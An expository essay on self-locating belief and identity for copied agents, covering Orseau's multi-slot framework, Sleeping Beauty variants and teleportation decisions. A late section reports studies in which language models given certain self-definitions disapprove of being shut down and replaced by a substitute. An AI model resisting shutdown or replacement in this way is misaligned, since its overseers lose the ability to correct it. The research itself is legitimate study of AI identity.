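Orseau's formula gives the thirder's answer here only because the coin toss is part of the environment. Suppose the agent instead treats "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" as two separate environments, each with a weight of one half. If it applies the formula within each environment and then averages, slot 2 gets one half of one half, or 1/4, which is the halfer's answer. The physical set-up is the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether the agent rescales across both outcomes or within each one.

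Jones and Müller describe Berry Groisman's attempt to dissolve the dispute. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, adding one green ball to a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The probability of adding a green ball on any toss is one half, but the probability of later drawing a green ball from the box approaches one third. On Groisman's account, halfers are answering a question about tosses and thirders a question about wakings. This explains why both answers seem reasonable, but it doesn't settle which number Beauty should use as her degree of belief when she has woken only once, in an experiment that happens only once.

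A larger experiment by Jones and Müller shows what each side has to accept. A machine turns an observer called Freya into $N$ copies, each asleep in a separate lab, and a fair coin is tossed in each lab. In their version heads triggers more copying, so a lab contains $M$ Freyas after heads and one after tails. With many labs, about half of the coins land heads, and nearly all of Freya's uncertainty is about which copy she is within a single world. Elga's principle therefore applies, and each Freya should give heads in her own lab a probability of $M/(M+1)$. With $M = 2$ this is two thirds, which leaves one third for the outcome without copying, as in the table of slots.

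In a 2026 revision, Jones and Müller add the assumption that irrelevant information should not change a probability. It follows that the number of other labs should make no difference, so the answer is the same when there is only one lab. If $M$ is 99, Freya should then be 99% sure that her lab's single fair coin landed heads. Wigner, an outside observer with exactly the same information, should assign heads a probability of one half. Jones and Müller prove that Elga's principle, the assumption about irrelevant information, and a consistency condition cannot all be true in this experiment. The consistency condition is that if Wigner is certain that someone with the same theory and knowledge is nearly sure of something, he should be nearly sure of it too.

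A double halfer can keep Elga's principle and agree with Wigner about a single lab, but then the probability of heads must depend on the number of labs. With $M = 2$, it is 0.50 for one lab, 0.58 for two, and 0.65 for ten, and it approaches two thirds as labs are added. It is hard to see why coins in other people's labs should affect Freya's belief about her own. A thirder avoids this but has to give up the consistency condition. That may be the smaller loss, because Freya can ask whether *she* will find herself in a lab where the coin landed heads, which is a different question from Wigner's about the coin. But the thirder's confidence is also uncomfortable. Adlam mentions Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who uses probabilities about his own location to decide which theory of physics is true and tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary.

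### What Freya should expect to see

So far, the copies already exist, and each of them has a definite location that it doesn't know. In another of Jones and Müller's thought experiments, Freya knows that the machine will duplicate her while she sleeps, and that one copy will wake in a blue room and the other in a green room. Before she falls asleep, she wonders which colour she will see. (Later in the experiment, the machine erases both copies' memories of the rooms and merges them into a single Freya. The multi-slot framework allows neither step, but the first half of the story is the same as the red and blue screens.)

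Jones and Müller argue that classical physics describes everything that happens in this experiment but gives Freya no probability for blue. There is one variable for what Freya sees before the duplication and two for afterwards, and none tracks "her" throughout. They use the name Restriction A for the claim that, in some experiments, a physical theory does not provide a joint probability distribution for the observations of all the agents involved. In Freya's case, the restriction applies even though there is only one agent at the start. She can choose to assign blue a probability of one half, but this adds an assumption to the physics.

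No experiment could confirm the number. Wigner can't count how often Freya "really" saw blue, because every run produces one Freya who saw blue and one who saw green. He could go through the machine himself and keep a tally, but every run would double the number of Wigners, and he would need a rule for choosing whose tally counts. Averaging over all of them just applies Elga's principle again. Müller, in *Algorithmic idealism*, calls this a private experiment, because only a participant can observe the outcome. Equal weights are also not the only option, since his own theory gives more weight to copies whose future observations are simpler given their memories.

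Whether Freya's question has an answer depends partly on what a person is. Parfit held that there may be no fact about which copy will be her, and that what matters is psychological continuity, which she has with both. On Lewis's view, a person is a whole life extended over time, so two people were present before the duplication, sharing a body as two roads can share a stretch. Freya can then be uncertain which of the two she is, although both are thinking the same thought with the same brain. Theodore Sider identifies a person with a momentary stage that has later counterparts. On his view, "I will wake in the blue room" and "I will wake in the green room" are both true, while "I will wake in both" is false. None of these views supplies a probability, though Lewis's makes the best sense of asking for one.

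Elga's principle does not strictly apply before the duplication, because there are not yet two people unsure which one they are. Jones and Müller suggest extending it by considering the moment when both copies exist but have not opened their eyes. Each copy should then give blue a probability of one half. If Freya expects to be one of them, and both will agree on one half, she should adopt that probability before the duplication. This is reasonable if "I will be one of them" makes sense, which a follower of Parfit would question. The argument also has a technical problem in Orseau's model, where each copy receives an observation before it computes anything. The copies therefore never go through a stage equivalent to having their eyes closed, unless their first observations happen to be the same.

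In a further case, Freya enters a closed lab, where the machine duplicates her, leaving one copy on the left side of the room and the other on the right. Wigner, who doesn't know about the duplication, sends a message asking which side she is on. Both copies reach for a button to answer. The one on the right presses hers first, and the lab destroys the other before she can answer. Wigner concludes that Freya was on the right. This is true of the Freya who answered, but his description leaves out the other copy.

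If Wigner, watching from outside, repeated this experiment and recorded how often the answer was "right", his records would measure which copy tends to be faster. If the right-hand button were easier to reach, he might record "right" every time. That would not show that Freya had no reason to expect to find herself on the left, because one of her successors always does, if only briefly. The experiment resembles a copy with delayed deletion, except that the lab's choice of which copy to destroy depends on both copies' reactions. This dependence would break the condition that keeps Orseau's copies from affecting one another. An environment that always destroyed the copy on the left would satisfy that condition.

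### Carrying beliefs across a split

Another approach is to ask how the copies' beliefs should relate to those of the agent that was copied. In *Belief Update across Fission* (2015), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposes a general rule that does not depend on a disputed theory of personal identity. He supports it with the same considerations that support ordinary conditioning.

Ordinary conditioning isn't enough for beliefs about one's own place and time, because those can become false even when nothing surprising happens. An agent that is certain it is in slot 1 at step 5 should soon be certain that it is at step 6, but conditioning only rules out possibilities, so it can't make that change. Schwarz's approach therefore adds a shift, much like the motion step in the robot's Bayes filter. The agent first moves the probability of each possibility to the situation that comes after it, then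 conditions on what it observes.

In a known environment, this can make the prediction that troubled Freya unnecessary. After the split, the successor that sees a red screen becomes certain that it is in slot 1, and the one that sees blue becomes certain that it is in slot 2. Neither needs to know how probable red was beforehand, as long as the shift gave both slots some weight.

The weights matter when the observations are the same or when the environment's behaviour is partly random. The agent could split the probability of a possibility equally between its two successors, or assign the full probability to each and then rescale. In the coin example, splitting equally gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is the halfer's answer, while assigning the full probability to each successor gives 1/3 each.

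The two options also differ when there is no coin. Suppose the environment copies an agent from slot 1 into slots 1 and 2, and one step later copies the agent in slot 2 into slots 2 and 3, leaving the one in slot 1 alone. All the observations are identical.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first copy, either option | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After the second copy, equal division | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
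| After the second copy, full inheritance | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Orseau's formula agrees with full inheritance, since all three slots are certain to hold the history. Equal division violates Elga's principle because it gives slot 1 twice the probability of each of the other two, even though the three agents are in the same world and cannot tell their situations apart. Full inheritance respects the principle, but the agent's probability of descending from the copy that stayed in slot 1 falls from one half to one third because the environment made another copy somewhere else. This happens even though the agent has learned nothing it did not already expect.

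### Whether any of these numbers is justified

Adlam argues that rationality does not require any such weights. Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Someone who wakes up without an alarm may not know what time it is. This uncertainty is only *superficially* self-locating, because each possible time belongs to a different possible world, such as one in which she slept for six hours or one in which she slept for seven. Biological processes determined how long she slept, and another person could assign the same probabilities to each possibility. Dr Evil's uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, because both possibilities belong to one world and no physical process placed him in one body rather than the other.

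The kidnapped robot's uncertainty is superficial, because an engineer could check how often kidnappings happen, but the uncertainty of two copies with the same history is pure. A small change can turn one kind into the other. Adlam imagines two copies who wake after experimenters have dyed one's hair blue and the other's green. If neither can detect any difference, their uncertainty about their hair colour is pure. If one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, the copy with sore eyes can wonder whether the blue dye is the one that stings. That is an ordinary question about chemicals, so its uncertainty is superficial.

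Betting might seem to settle what Freya should believe. In Jones and Müller's experiment with $M = 2$, each Freya can pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if her lab's coin landed heads. With 1,000 labs, about 1,000 copies gain 34 cents each and about 500 lose 66 cents each, so together they make about $10. A Freya who gave heads a probability of one half would have refused the ticket. Wigner, outside a single lab, should refuse it because he would lose 16 cents on average.

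But Adlam doubts that an agent has to care about the total winnings of everyone who is indistinguishable from it. Let $W_S(i)$ be what copy $i$ wins if all the copies follow strategy $S$, and let $c_i$ be how much the agent cares about that copy. The goal is then to maximise

$$G = \sum_i c_i W_S(i)$$

and the copies should bet as if the probability of being copy $i$ were $c_i / \sum_j c_j$. Equal concern produces equal probabilities, and any other pattern of concern produces its own. Probabilities of this kind only encode what the agent already values. By contrast, a gambler who wants to win as much as possible from a die still has to find out whether it is loaded.

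In one of Adlam's examples, adapted from David Albert, five copies spend a year in comas. Experimenters randomly give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to her number. On waking, but before learning anything about her size, each copy bets on which number she has. If they want as many winners as possible, they should all bet on 1. If they value winnings in proportion to the winner's body mass, and the copy with 10 has become more than twice as heavy as a copy with 1, they should all bet on 10. Weighting copies by mass is eccentric, but other unequal weights are sensible. For example, a copy that the environment will delete at the next step can't spend its winnings, so an agent could reasonably ignore it when betting.

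Adlam's other argument, about belief itself, is that indifference always requires a way of dividing up the possibilities. Dividing a die's outcomes into "1" and "not 1", for example, doesn't justify giving 1 a 50% chance. For dice, the physical process shows which division is right, and people can test it by rolling. A pure case has no such process and no test, so "one share for each observer" is a stipulation. She raises a related objection to Elga's comparison. When the experimenters wake only one person, each outcome of the coin has just one candidate, and the uncertainty is superficial. When they wake both, part of the uncertainty is pure, so the 10% need not carry over. This objection does more to show that her position is consistent than to refute Elga's, because the difference between the cases blocks the comparison only if pure cases lack rational constraints.

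In the coin example, the probability of heads stays at one half on her view, because a coin toss is a physical process. The agent may then divide the other half between the two tails slots however it likes. Its probability of being in slot 2 can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and so can its probability of seeing blue next.

David Builes defends indifference on the grounds that no consideration could favour one centred world over another that is just like it. An agent that thought it was probably in slot 1 would also know that its twin in slot 2 thought the same. Adlam replies that where no reasons are possible, there may be no right answer, and that such disagreement is harmless if agents are free to choose.

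The best reply seems to appeal to accuracy. Suppose two identical copies each assign probability $p$ to being in slot 1. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ for the copy in slot 1 and $p^2$ for the copy in slot 2. The total is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.5, while $p = 0.9$ gives 0.82. An agent may not care about its twin's money, but a rule for forming beliefs is surely worse if it makes half the agents who use it confidently wrong. Adlam concedes that epistemic goals may be less free than practical ones. She responds that once someone has chosen the goal, the probabilities follow by arithmetic and there is nothing left to discover. That is true, but some goals are still better than others. When a single program runs in two slots, judging it by its errors in both is less arbitrary than judging it by its errors in slot 1 alone.

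This supports equal weights within one known world, but it does not settle the probability of heads. Minimising the expected total error of all the agents gives a probability of one third, while minimising the expected average error in each run gives one half.

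## Which future observations an agent should plan for

An agent may know exactly where its copies will be and what each of them will observe. It still has to decide which of those observations belong in its plans. Orseau lists some candidates in *The Multi-slot Framework*, one of his two papers in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). An agent in slot $i$ could plan for the observations of:

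- whichever agent is in slot 1;
- whichever agent is in slot $i$;
- at step $t$, the agent in the slot whose number is the $t$-th prime;
- the first of its copies;
- all of its copies, with some weighting;
- only the copies that receive the lowest reward;
- every agent with exactly the same history, whether or not they share an ancestor;
- every agent that has ever output the actions 11011;
- every agent that shares an ancestor with it.

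An agent could follow the prime-number rule or the 11011 rule, and the environment's probabilities don't rule out either one, though both are absurd as accounts of a self. The last rule covers the whole population. Orseau's definitions start with a single agent in slot 1, so all later agents share an ancestor.

Since Orseau holds that an agent's identity consists in how it plans its future, each rule on the list is also a theory of what the agent is. In his slides, Orseau proposes a test in which a rational agent is offered a reward for an action that has some further consequence, such as teleportation. He takes a refusal to show that something in that consequence doesn't preserve the agent's identity, because the agent that would collect the reward is not one it plans for. But the agent may also refuse because the reward is too small. For example, an agent that averages over two copies,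 one of which gets nothing, can turn down a modest reward even though it counts both copies as its future.

Orseau works out three of the possible agents in detail. The copy-centred agent is a "contentist", because its identity follows the information in its memory. The two slot-centred agents are "locationists", because their identity depends on a slot in the environment.

### The copy-centred agent

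The simplest way to plan for all copies is to add up their rewards, giving each copy a weight of 1. This fails if the copies multiply too quickly. Suppose the environment doubles the number of agents at every step and gives each one a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step contributes 1.8 times as much as the last, so the total is infinite. The total is also infinite if every agent gets a reward of 2, so the agent can't tell from the totals that this would be better.

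A discount factor below 0.5 would make this total finite, but other environments make three copies at each step, or a hundred, so no fixed discount factor above zero works for all of them. Discounted sums stay finite when the population stays small or dies out, as in the computing job that Hahn and colleagues split into three. An agent that must handle every computable environment needs an alternative to these sums.

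Orseau therefore gives the copies made at each step weights that add up to one. Let $\dot\nu(\dot c^{\,ij}_t \mid h_{\prec t}a)$ be the probability that the environment copies an agent with history $h_{\prec t}$ from slot $i$ to slot $j$ after action $a$. The weight of the copy in slot $j$ is

$$P^{ij}_{\dot\nu}(h_{\prec t}a) := \frac{\dot\nu(\dot c^{\,ij}_t \mid h_{\prec t}a)}{\sum_k \dot\nu(\dot c^{\,ik}_t \mid h_{\prec t}a)}$$

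In a deterministic environment, this is one divided by the number of copies. The value of an action to the copy-centred agent, in slightly simplified notation, is then

$$V^{cpy}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t},a) := \sum_i P^i_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t}) \sum_j P^{ij}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t}a) \sum_o \dot\mu(\dot c^{\,ij}_t\, o^{\,j} \mid h_{\prec t}a)\,\bigl[\,r(o) + \gamma V^{cpy}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t}ao)\,\bigr]$$

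Reading from left to right:

1. $P^i$ is the probability that the agent is now in slot $i$, from the formula in the previous section.
2. $P^{ij}$ is the weight of the copy that would go from slot $i$ to slot $j$.
3. The term with $\dot\mu$ is the probability that the environment makes this copy and shows it observation $o$.
4. The bracket contains the reward for that observation plus the discounted value of what follows, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

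For the earlier red and blue screens, this gives the average of 0.5.

### Why the plan cannot pass on the slot

The last term, $V^{cpy}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t}ao)$, depends only on what the copy will remember. It could also have depended on the slot number $j$, since the formula treats each slot separately. Orseau leaves $j$ out to ensure time consistency, which means that the action an agent predicts it will take in a situation is the one it takes when the situation arises.

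In one example of what would go wrong, an agent in slot 1 can agree to be copied or refuse. If it agrees, the environment copies it into slots 1 and 2, and both copies see the same grey screen and get no reward. At the next step, each copy presses a button. The left button gives a reward of 1 in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2. The right button gives 0 in slot 1 and 3 in slot 2.

A planner that carried the slot number forward would expect the copy in slot 1 to press left and the copy in slot 2 to press right, for an average reward of 2. But the copies run the same program on the same memory, so they must press the same button. The best they can do is press right, for an average of 1.5. If refusing to be copied led to a guaranteed reward of 1.8 at the second step, this planner would still agree to be copied and would get a lower average reward than if it had refused.

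### The static slot-centred agent

A static slot-centred agent plans for one slot, which its designer chooses in advance:

$$V^{sta,i}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t},a) := \sum_o \dot\mu(\dot c^{\,ii}_t\, o^{\,i} \mid h_{\prec t}a,\; \dot c^{\,ii}_{\prec t})\,\bigl[\,r(o) + \gamma V^{sta,i}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t}ao)\,\bigr]$$

This formula has no sum over slots. The term $\dot c^{\,ii}_t$ means that an observation counts only if the agent stays in slot $i$ at this step. The condition $\dot c^{\,ii}_{\prec t}$ means that the agent assumes it has been in slot $i$ at every earlier step. If its history makes that impossible, the value is zero.

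All the copies of such an agent plan for the same slot. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account, the only one whose balance the agent wants to maximise. A copy in slot 2 that doesn't know where it is will act as if it were in slot 1. In the example with the buttons, both copies press left, and the one in slot 2 gets nothing. If a copy knows it is in slot 2, every action is worth zero to it. Since Orseau breaks ties in favour of the first action in a fixed order, the copy outputs that action for ever.

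The comparison with a bank account is inexact. In the earlier four-step example, an agent leaves slot 1 as a copy, spends two steps in slot 2, and then returns. A bank account would receive whatever the agent earned after returning, but the static agent's formula doesn't count it. Orseau calls the terms that exclude such cases "arguable". Without them, the agent would have to consider the actions of other agents that might arrive in its slot, which he treats as an open problem.

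### The dynamic slot-centred agent

A dynamic slot-centred agent plans for the slot that it is in now. Because it may not know which slot that is, its value function has two parts:

$$V^{dyn}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t},a) := \sum_i P^i_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t})\, V^{dyn,i}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t},a)$$

$$V^{dyn,i}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t},a) := \sum_o \dot\mu(\dot c^{\,ii}_t\, o^{\,i} \mid h_{\prec t}a)\,\bigl[\,r(o) + \gamma V^{dyn,i}_{\dot\mu}(h_{\prec t}ao,\,a')\,\bigr]$$

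The top line averages over the slots the agent might occupy. The bottom line gives the value of what will happen in slot $i$ and keeps $i$ fixed however far ahead the agent looks. The agent's successor will choose the action $a'$ by maximising $V^{dyn}$, which includes the successor's uncertainty about where it is, so it may not choose the action that is best for slot $i$.

In the button example, the agent knows before the copying that it is in slot 1, so it wants its successor there to press left. But each successor will assign a probability of one half to being in slot 1 and one half to being in slot 2. They will value left at 0.5 and right at 1.5, so they will press right, and slot 1 will get nothing. Time consistency requires the agent to plan for that result, even though its successor in slot 1 would be pursuing a goal the agent doesn't share.

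Suppose that refusing the copying leads to a reward of 0.5 at the second step. The three agents then compare the following rewards, leaving out the discount, which is the same for all of them:

| Agent | Button the copies would press | Value of agreeing | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | Right | 1.5 | 0.5 | Agrees |
| Static, slot 1 | Left | 1 | 0.5 | Agrees |
| Dynamic | Right | 0 | 0.5 | Refuses |

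The static and dynamic agents both start out wanting only rewards in slot 1, yet they make opposite choices. If each slot had a sign showing its number, the dynamic agent would change its choice. The copy in slot 1 would know where it was and press left, so agreeing would be worth 1. The dynamic agent would therefore give up some reward to have its successors know which slot they are in.

Slot-centred planning restores the single stream of observations that the agent lost through copying, because, as Orseau points out in his slides, at most one agent can be in the slot at any step. The drawback is that both slot-centred formulas give an ordinary move the same value as deletion. If the copy set of slot 1 is {2}, slot 1 is empty afterwards, and nothing that happens in slot 2 counts towards the value.

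### When chance decides where the copies go

Applying Orseau's definitions to an environment that makes copies at random reveals a flaw in the copy-centred formula that neither of his papers mentions.

In the coin example from the previous section, the environment adds a copy in slot 2 only on tails. If every copy gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 1 whichever way the coin lands, so the step should be worth 1.

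The copy weights are 2/3 for slot 1 and 1/3 for slot 2, the same numbers as the slot probabilities in that example. The formula then multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment makes the copy:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The missing sixth comes from counting the same uncertainty twice. The copy in slot 2 has a low weight because it may not exist, and the formula then discounts it again for the same reason. If $p_j$ is the probability that slot $j$ receives the agent, the factors for a single step add up to

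$$\frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{\sum_j p_j}$$

which equals 1 only if every $p_j$ is either 0 or 1. The number of copies doesn't even have to be random. An agent that moves to one of two slots with equal probability always has exactly one successor, but the factors add up to only one half:

| What the environment does | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Orseau's formula | Averaging within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
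| Copies the agent into both slots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves it on heads, copies it into both on tails | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Puts it in slot 1 on heads, slot 2 on tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Leaves it on heads, deletes it on tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under Orseau's formula, a random move with no risk of deletion is as bad as a 50% chance of deletion. This error compounds with each move. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that moves at random at every step and gets a reward of 1 each time has a value of about 0.91. Staying in one place for a reward of 0.1 per step has a value of 1, so the copy-centred agent would give up nine tenths of its reward to avoid moving.

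Orseau included the probability as well as the weight to account for the risk of deletion. He notes that if the environment is equally likely to copy the agent to one slot or delete it, the copy's weight is still 1, so only the probability reflects that risk. The last column of the table shows a repair that still accounts for it. The repair averages over the copies in each possible copy set, then averages the results across copy sets according to each set's probability. A multi-slot environment already supplies these probabilities.

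The flaw doesn't affect deterministic environments, including those where Orseau tests whether his agents accept teleportation. It also disappears if the agent treats heads and tails as two separate deterministic environments, each with a weight of one half, because the step is worth 1 in both and so 1 overall. The step's value, like the agent's belief about the coin, therefore depends on whether the toss is modeled as a random event within one environment or as uncertainty between two.

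### Whether copies should count equally

Even without randomness, using equal weights is a choice. Orseau writes that he chose them "arbitrarily", to keep the value finite, and many other sets of weights would also do that. In the slides, Orseau says the copy-centred agent can be interpreted either as caring about all its direct copies or as predicting that it will become one of them without knowing which.

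Neither interpretation fully supports the formula. If the agent cares about its copies, it is hard to see why it should average their rewards. Suppose it can either stay alone and get a reward of 1, or be copied, in which case the original still gets 1 and the copy gets 0.8. Copying lowers the average to 0.9, so the agent refuses to be copied, although the copy would be doing well and the original would lose nothing. Someone who cared about both would more naturally add the rewards, which brings back the infinite totals.

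Averaging makes more sense if the agent expects to become one of its copies, because the average is then an ordinary expected value. But computing it requires a probability of becoming each copy, and Freya's case showed that a complete description of the duplication doesn't include these probabilities. Equal probabilities are a reasonable choice for copies that can't tell themselves apart, but less obviously reasonable for copies that will see different screens in the same step that creates them.

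The formula also combines the two ways of dividing weight from the previous section. The agent uses equal division at every split when looking ahead, and full inheritance when estimating which slot it is in. The two methods conflict in the earlier three-slot example, where the second round of copying splits only the agent in slot 2.

Suppose that, along with this second round of copying, the environment gives the agent in slot 1 a reward of 1 and the other two nothing. At the start, the copy-centred agent values this reward at one half, before discounting. Now suppose that all three agents see a grey screen first, and the one in slot 1 gets its reward a step later. The copy-centred agent now values the reward at one third, again before discounting. The delay should lower the value only by one step of discounting, since the same agent receives the same reward. The value drops further because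 the formula estimates the agent's slot again after the grey screen, this time with three equal candidates.

### Where one slot ends and another begins

Slot-centred agents avoid the problem of weighting copies, but their choices depend on how someone divides the environment into slots. In the slides, Orseau equates a slot with a robot body "as a first approximation", but slots could also be rooms. A robot that rolls from the kitchen into the hall stays in the same slot if slots are bodies, but changes slots if they are rooms. Its camera images, rewards and memories are the same either way. A dynamic slot-centred agent would roll into the hall for a slightly larger reward if slots were bodies. If they were rooms, it would stay in the kitchen as long as it could earn any reward there, however large the reward in the hall.

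Orseau compares ordinary movement with two kinds of teleportation. The classical kind uses Parfit's device. In the other, the traveller goes through a wormhole, a shortcut through space. Orseau considers this much more like ordinary movement, because the traveller is never scanned or duplicated and exists continuously.

Orseau describes movement, from the traveller's point of view, as a smooth, slow change in what one observes, and teleportation as an immediate change. Passing through a wormhole is a smooth but very steep change, so the difference between walking and teleporting is partly how fast observations change. Orseau asks whether wormhole travel is like moving, whether moving is like classical teleportation, and whether we could ever know, but he leaves all three questions open.

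Walking into the next room, passing through a wormhole, and being scanned and rebuilt can each take one step and have the copy set {2}. In that case, the multi-slot framework can't distinguish them, so a slot-centred agent that refuses to be scanned and rebuilt must also refuse to walk into the next room.

Slots could follow physical continuity, so that a body travelling along an unbroken path never leaves its slot. That would distinguish the wormhole from the scanner, but it requires information about paths that the framework doesn't contain. It is also unclear what would count as an unbroken path for software, since an operating system can move a running program between processor cores without changing what it computes.

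This objection is weaker when someone chose the slot for a reason. A program that controls the heating in one greenhouse should attend to that greenhouse, even if copies of it run elsewhere. But this is a goal about a place, and it doesn't need a theory about which observations are the program's own. The copy-centred agent is less sensitive to how the slots are numbered. When the destination is certain, it gives a move the same value under any numbering, but when the destination is random, the double counting makes the value depend on the numbering. For a robot that rolls into one of two rooms at random, the factor is 1 if slots are bodies and one half if they are rooms.

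### What language models count as themselves

Orseau's agents get their definition of a self from a formula. Researchers have recently begun to ask which definitions language models adopt, since companies run many copies of the same model at once. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with an experiment that *Models differ in identity propensities* describes in detail. Each model receives one of seven system prompts (standing instructions for a conversation) that tell it what it is. Six of them identify it as this one conversation, the trained parameters, all instances running at the moment, the model family across versions, a character, or the model together with its tools, memory and social context. The seventh says only that it is an AI assistant. The model then rates switching to each of the seven descriptions from 1 to 5. The descriptions appear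 in random order without their names, and the model must give its reasons before its ratings.

The researchers tested 13 models. When the prompt assigned one of the six fuller descriptions, the models chose that description as their favourite in 75% to 96% of trials. Under the minimal prompt they preferred to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 liked "character" best. They disagreed most about "all instances", the closest to a copy-centred view. GPT-4o rated it among its top choices, while GPT-5.2 never chose it, even when its prompt assigned it. This suggests that most models can accept several different boundaries, but a model's approval of the description in its prompt is weak evidence that the description makes sense. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reports a similar test of five models with deliberately contradictory descriptions. Coherent versions scored better overall,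 but in 36 of 48 set-ups, models that were assigned a contradictory description still gave it the highest average rating. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o accounted for most of this effect.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, used training to install the definitions. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions. The dialogues explain what "I" refers to and when it ends, and Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a wish or a value judgement. They then asked each model whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, and whether it approved of a plan to shut it down and give its work to a substitute. The averages over the five models were:

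| What "I" refers to | An identical deployment is "me" | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added definition | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Parameters | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| This running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with their parameters answered much as a contentist would, and models that identified with one running process rejected both substitutes, as a locationist would. The answers in the "me" column mostly confirm that the training worked, because the definitions already imply them. The approval columns are more informative, since the dialogues contained no instruction to protect whatever a model identified with. However, Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, and the models only answered hypothetical multiple-choice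 questions, so the results don't establish that a model would act on its definition if someone were really about to replace it.

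## When an agent with full knowledge agrees to be teleported

An agent's value function determines which future it plans for, so it should also determine whether the agent agrees to be teleported. Orseau tests this in *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* with two deterministic environments. In both, a single agent starts in slot 1. At every step it chooses between action 0, which leaves it where it is for a reward of $R'$, and action 1, which sends it to the next slot for a reward of $R$. The environments differ only in what they do with the original. The agents are versions of AIMU, so they know all of this in advance, including when a deletion will happen.

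### Cut-and-paste

The cut-and-paste environment is the earlier world of numbered places, except that each place is now a slot. Action 1 empties slot $i$ and fills slot $i+1$ in one step. $R$ is positive, and $R'$ is positive or zero.

The copy-centred agent always has exactly one successor here, so that successor has a weight of 1. The agent also knows which slot it is in, because it can count its own moves. Its two options are worth

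$$V(\text{stay}) = R' + \gamma V_{\text{next}}, \qquad V(\text{move}) = R + \gamma V_{\text{next}}$$

The last term is the same in both, because the agent will face the same choice with the same rewards wherever it is. It therefore moves if $R$ is larger than $R'$, even by only 1%, and stays otherwise.

The dynamic slot-centred agent counts only the rewards in the slot it occupies now. Moving would empty that slot and is therefore worth 0, while staying is worth at least $R'$. If $R'$ is positive, the agent stays however large $R$ is. With $R' = 0.001$ and $R = 1{,}000{,}000$, it stays and expects a total of 0.01 (at $\gamma = 0.9$). If $R'$ is zero, both actions are worth 0, and the agent stays only because Orseau breaks ties in favour of action 0.

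A static agent assigned to slot 1 behaves the same way. The two agents would behave differently if the environment once moved them to slot 2 against their will. The dynamic agent would then refuse to leave slot 2, even to return to slot 1, while the static agent would find every action worthless.

### Copy with delayed deletion

A program could end up in the other experiment by accident. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes a network transfer in which someone sends an agent to a new location and mistakenly fails to delete it at the source. If someone then notices the leftover agent and deletes it, the transfer ends as intended, but later than planned.

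In Orseau's version, action 1 leaves the agent in slot $i$ with a reward of 0 and puts a copy in slot $i+1$ with a reward of $R$. At the next step the environment deletes the agent in slot $i$, whatever it does. The environment picks it out by its history, since it is the agent whose last action was 1 and whose last observation was 0. (If $R$ were also 0, the environment would delete both.) Here is what happens if the surviving agent copies itself twice and then stays:

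| Step | Surviving agent's choice | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy | 0 | $R$ | – |
| 2 | Copy | (deleted) | 0 | $R$ |
| 3 | Stay | – | (deleted) | $R'$ |

Both slot-centred agents refuse again if $R'$ is positive. After a copy, the original slot yields 0 and is then empty, so copying, like moving, is worth 0 to them.

The copy-centred agent can be persuaded, at a price. Let $W$ be the value of copying at every opportunity. Each copy has a weight of one half. The original gets 0 and has no future. The new copy gets $R$ and then faces the same choice again, which is worth $W$ one step later:

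$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R + \gamma W)$$

Collecting the terms in $W$ gives $W(1 - \gamma/2) = R/2$, and so

$$W = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}$$

Let $N$ be the value of never copying. Then $N = R' + \gamma N$, which gives $N = R'/(1-\gamma)$. The choice looks the same every time it comes up, so the agent has nothing to gain from copying on some occasions and not on others. It copies if $W$ is larger than $N$:

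$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The printed proof, in the volume edited by Goertzel and colleagues, labels the copying action 0 instead of 1, swaps the two copies' rewards and gives the new copy the wrong slot number. These slips don't affect the result, because the calculation above follows the environment's definition and reaches the same threshold.

| $\gamma$ | Always copying | Never copying | Copies if $R$ exceeds |
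|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.67R$ | $2R'$ | $3R'$ |
| 0.9 | $0.91R$ | $10R'$ | $11R'$ |
| 0.99 | $0.99R$ | $100R'$ | $101R'$ |

### Where the factor of 11 comes from

The threshold for $R$ is the same if the agent copies itself once and then stays put forever, and this case is the easiest to understand. Take $R' = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Without copying, the agent's future is worth 10. With copying, one copy gets $R$ now and a future worth 9, and the other gets nothing. Their average, $(R+9)/2$, is more than 10 only if $R$ is more than 11. $R$ has to make up for the 1 that the surviving copy would have earned at this step and the 10 that the other copy loses.

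If the agent keeps copying, the weight of the surviving line halves each time, falling to 1/1,024 after ten copies. The first doomed copy, which lasted one step, still has a weight of 1/2, 512 times as much. Yet there have never been more than two agents at once, and one of them has collected $R$ at every step.

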